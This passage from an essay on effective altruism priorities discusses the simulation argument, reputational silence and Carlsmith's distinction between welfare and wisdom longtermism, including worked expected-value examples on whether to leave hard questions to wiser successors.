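Abstract work on priorities can attract money and interest, at least when the topic is cluelessness. In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Competition* offered prizes, funded by Macroscopic Ventures, for essays criticising DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 entries, but the first prize was $2,500, which won't support anyone for long. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had changed their minds much.

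Bostrom's career counts against this explanation, since the simulation argument helped make him well known. But he already had an academic post, and a junior policy researcher might fare worse. An anonymous survey comparing what people believe with what they are willing to say at work would be much better evidence than one person's career.

Protecting a reputation can be a good reason for silence. If mentioning simulators would make a minister stop listening to advice on AI, an organisation may do more good by leaving simulators out of its public reports. But this doesn't justify leaving them out of a private discussion about grants, which the minister would never hear about.

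### Leaving the questions to wiser people

Someone who can't settle these questions may hope that later generations will. In his concluding chapter, Carlsmith contrasts welfare longtermism, which values the future mainly for the sake of the people who will live in it, with wisdom longtermism, which aims for a civilisation wise and capable enough to understand questions like these and act on the answers.

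The two kinds can lead to different choices between gambles. A 0.00001% chance of a billion galaxies is worth 100 galaxies on average, so a total utilitarian who cares about the number of happy lives should prefer it to one galaxy for certain. Carlsmith suggests that someone who mainly wants a wise future might take the one galaxy, since it could be enough to support a civilisation that could work out what matters. But an AI catastrophe could prevent either kind of future, so prioritising wisdom over welfare would probably leave most AI safety budgets unchanged.

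In *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, a podcast interview (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), Carlsmith gives another reason for keeping options open. People who think they understand the universe better than they do may commit humanity to one vision of the future, or refuse to cooperate with those who disagree. He also borrows an image from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* of somebody digging a hole by hand while a bulldozer is on its way. If humanity is about to get much better at answering hard questions, a year spent on the simulation argument now may achieve little. He would concentrate on decisions that people have to make before then and might later regret.

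This position is attractive, but it is also very convenient for people who already work on AI risk. Carlsmith wonders if the fit is "suspiciously good". A funder who was leaving the questions to later generations would presumably pay for work on making those generations wiser, as well as on keeping them alive. Bostrom recommended something like this in 2014, when he suggested building up civilisation's capacity to think wisely about such matters. The position would also be more convincing if funders had said at the time that they were postponing the questions. Cotra, at least, wasn't leaving the simulation argument to the distant future, since she hoped somebody else would take it up soon.

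Carlsmith's own objection is more serious. If we live in a simulation, or if most civilisations at our stage fail, there may never be wiser successors, whatever we do.

Suppose our best answer to some question has a 55% chance of being right, our successors' answer would have a 95% chance, and a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses. Acting now then gains 10% of what is at stake, on average. Waiting gains 90% if the successors exist and nothing if they don't, so waiting is better only if their chance of existing is above about 11%. In the example used to explain Grace's argument, SIA lowered our chance of spreading through space to 0.2%. If our chance of having wiser successors were that low, waiting would gain less than 0.2% on average.

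A person needs a rough answer to the simulation argument before deciding whether to postpone work on it. Someone who puts the chance that we are simulated at 20%, and doesn't expect most civilisations to fail, can reasonably wait, but someone who is nearly certain that we are simulated would need a different reason to wait.

Waiting also makes more sense for some questions than for others. Nobody can run ancestor simulations yet, so deciding later whether to ban them does little harm. But a funder has to decide this year how to divide this year's money between people alive now and the far future, and Tomasik's ratio is about that choice. Carlsmith accepts that caution sometimes makes people act too late on a strange conclusion that is true.
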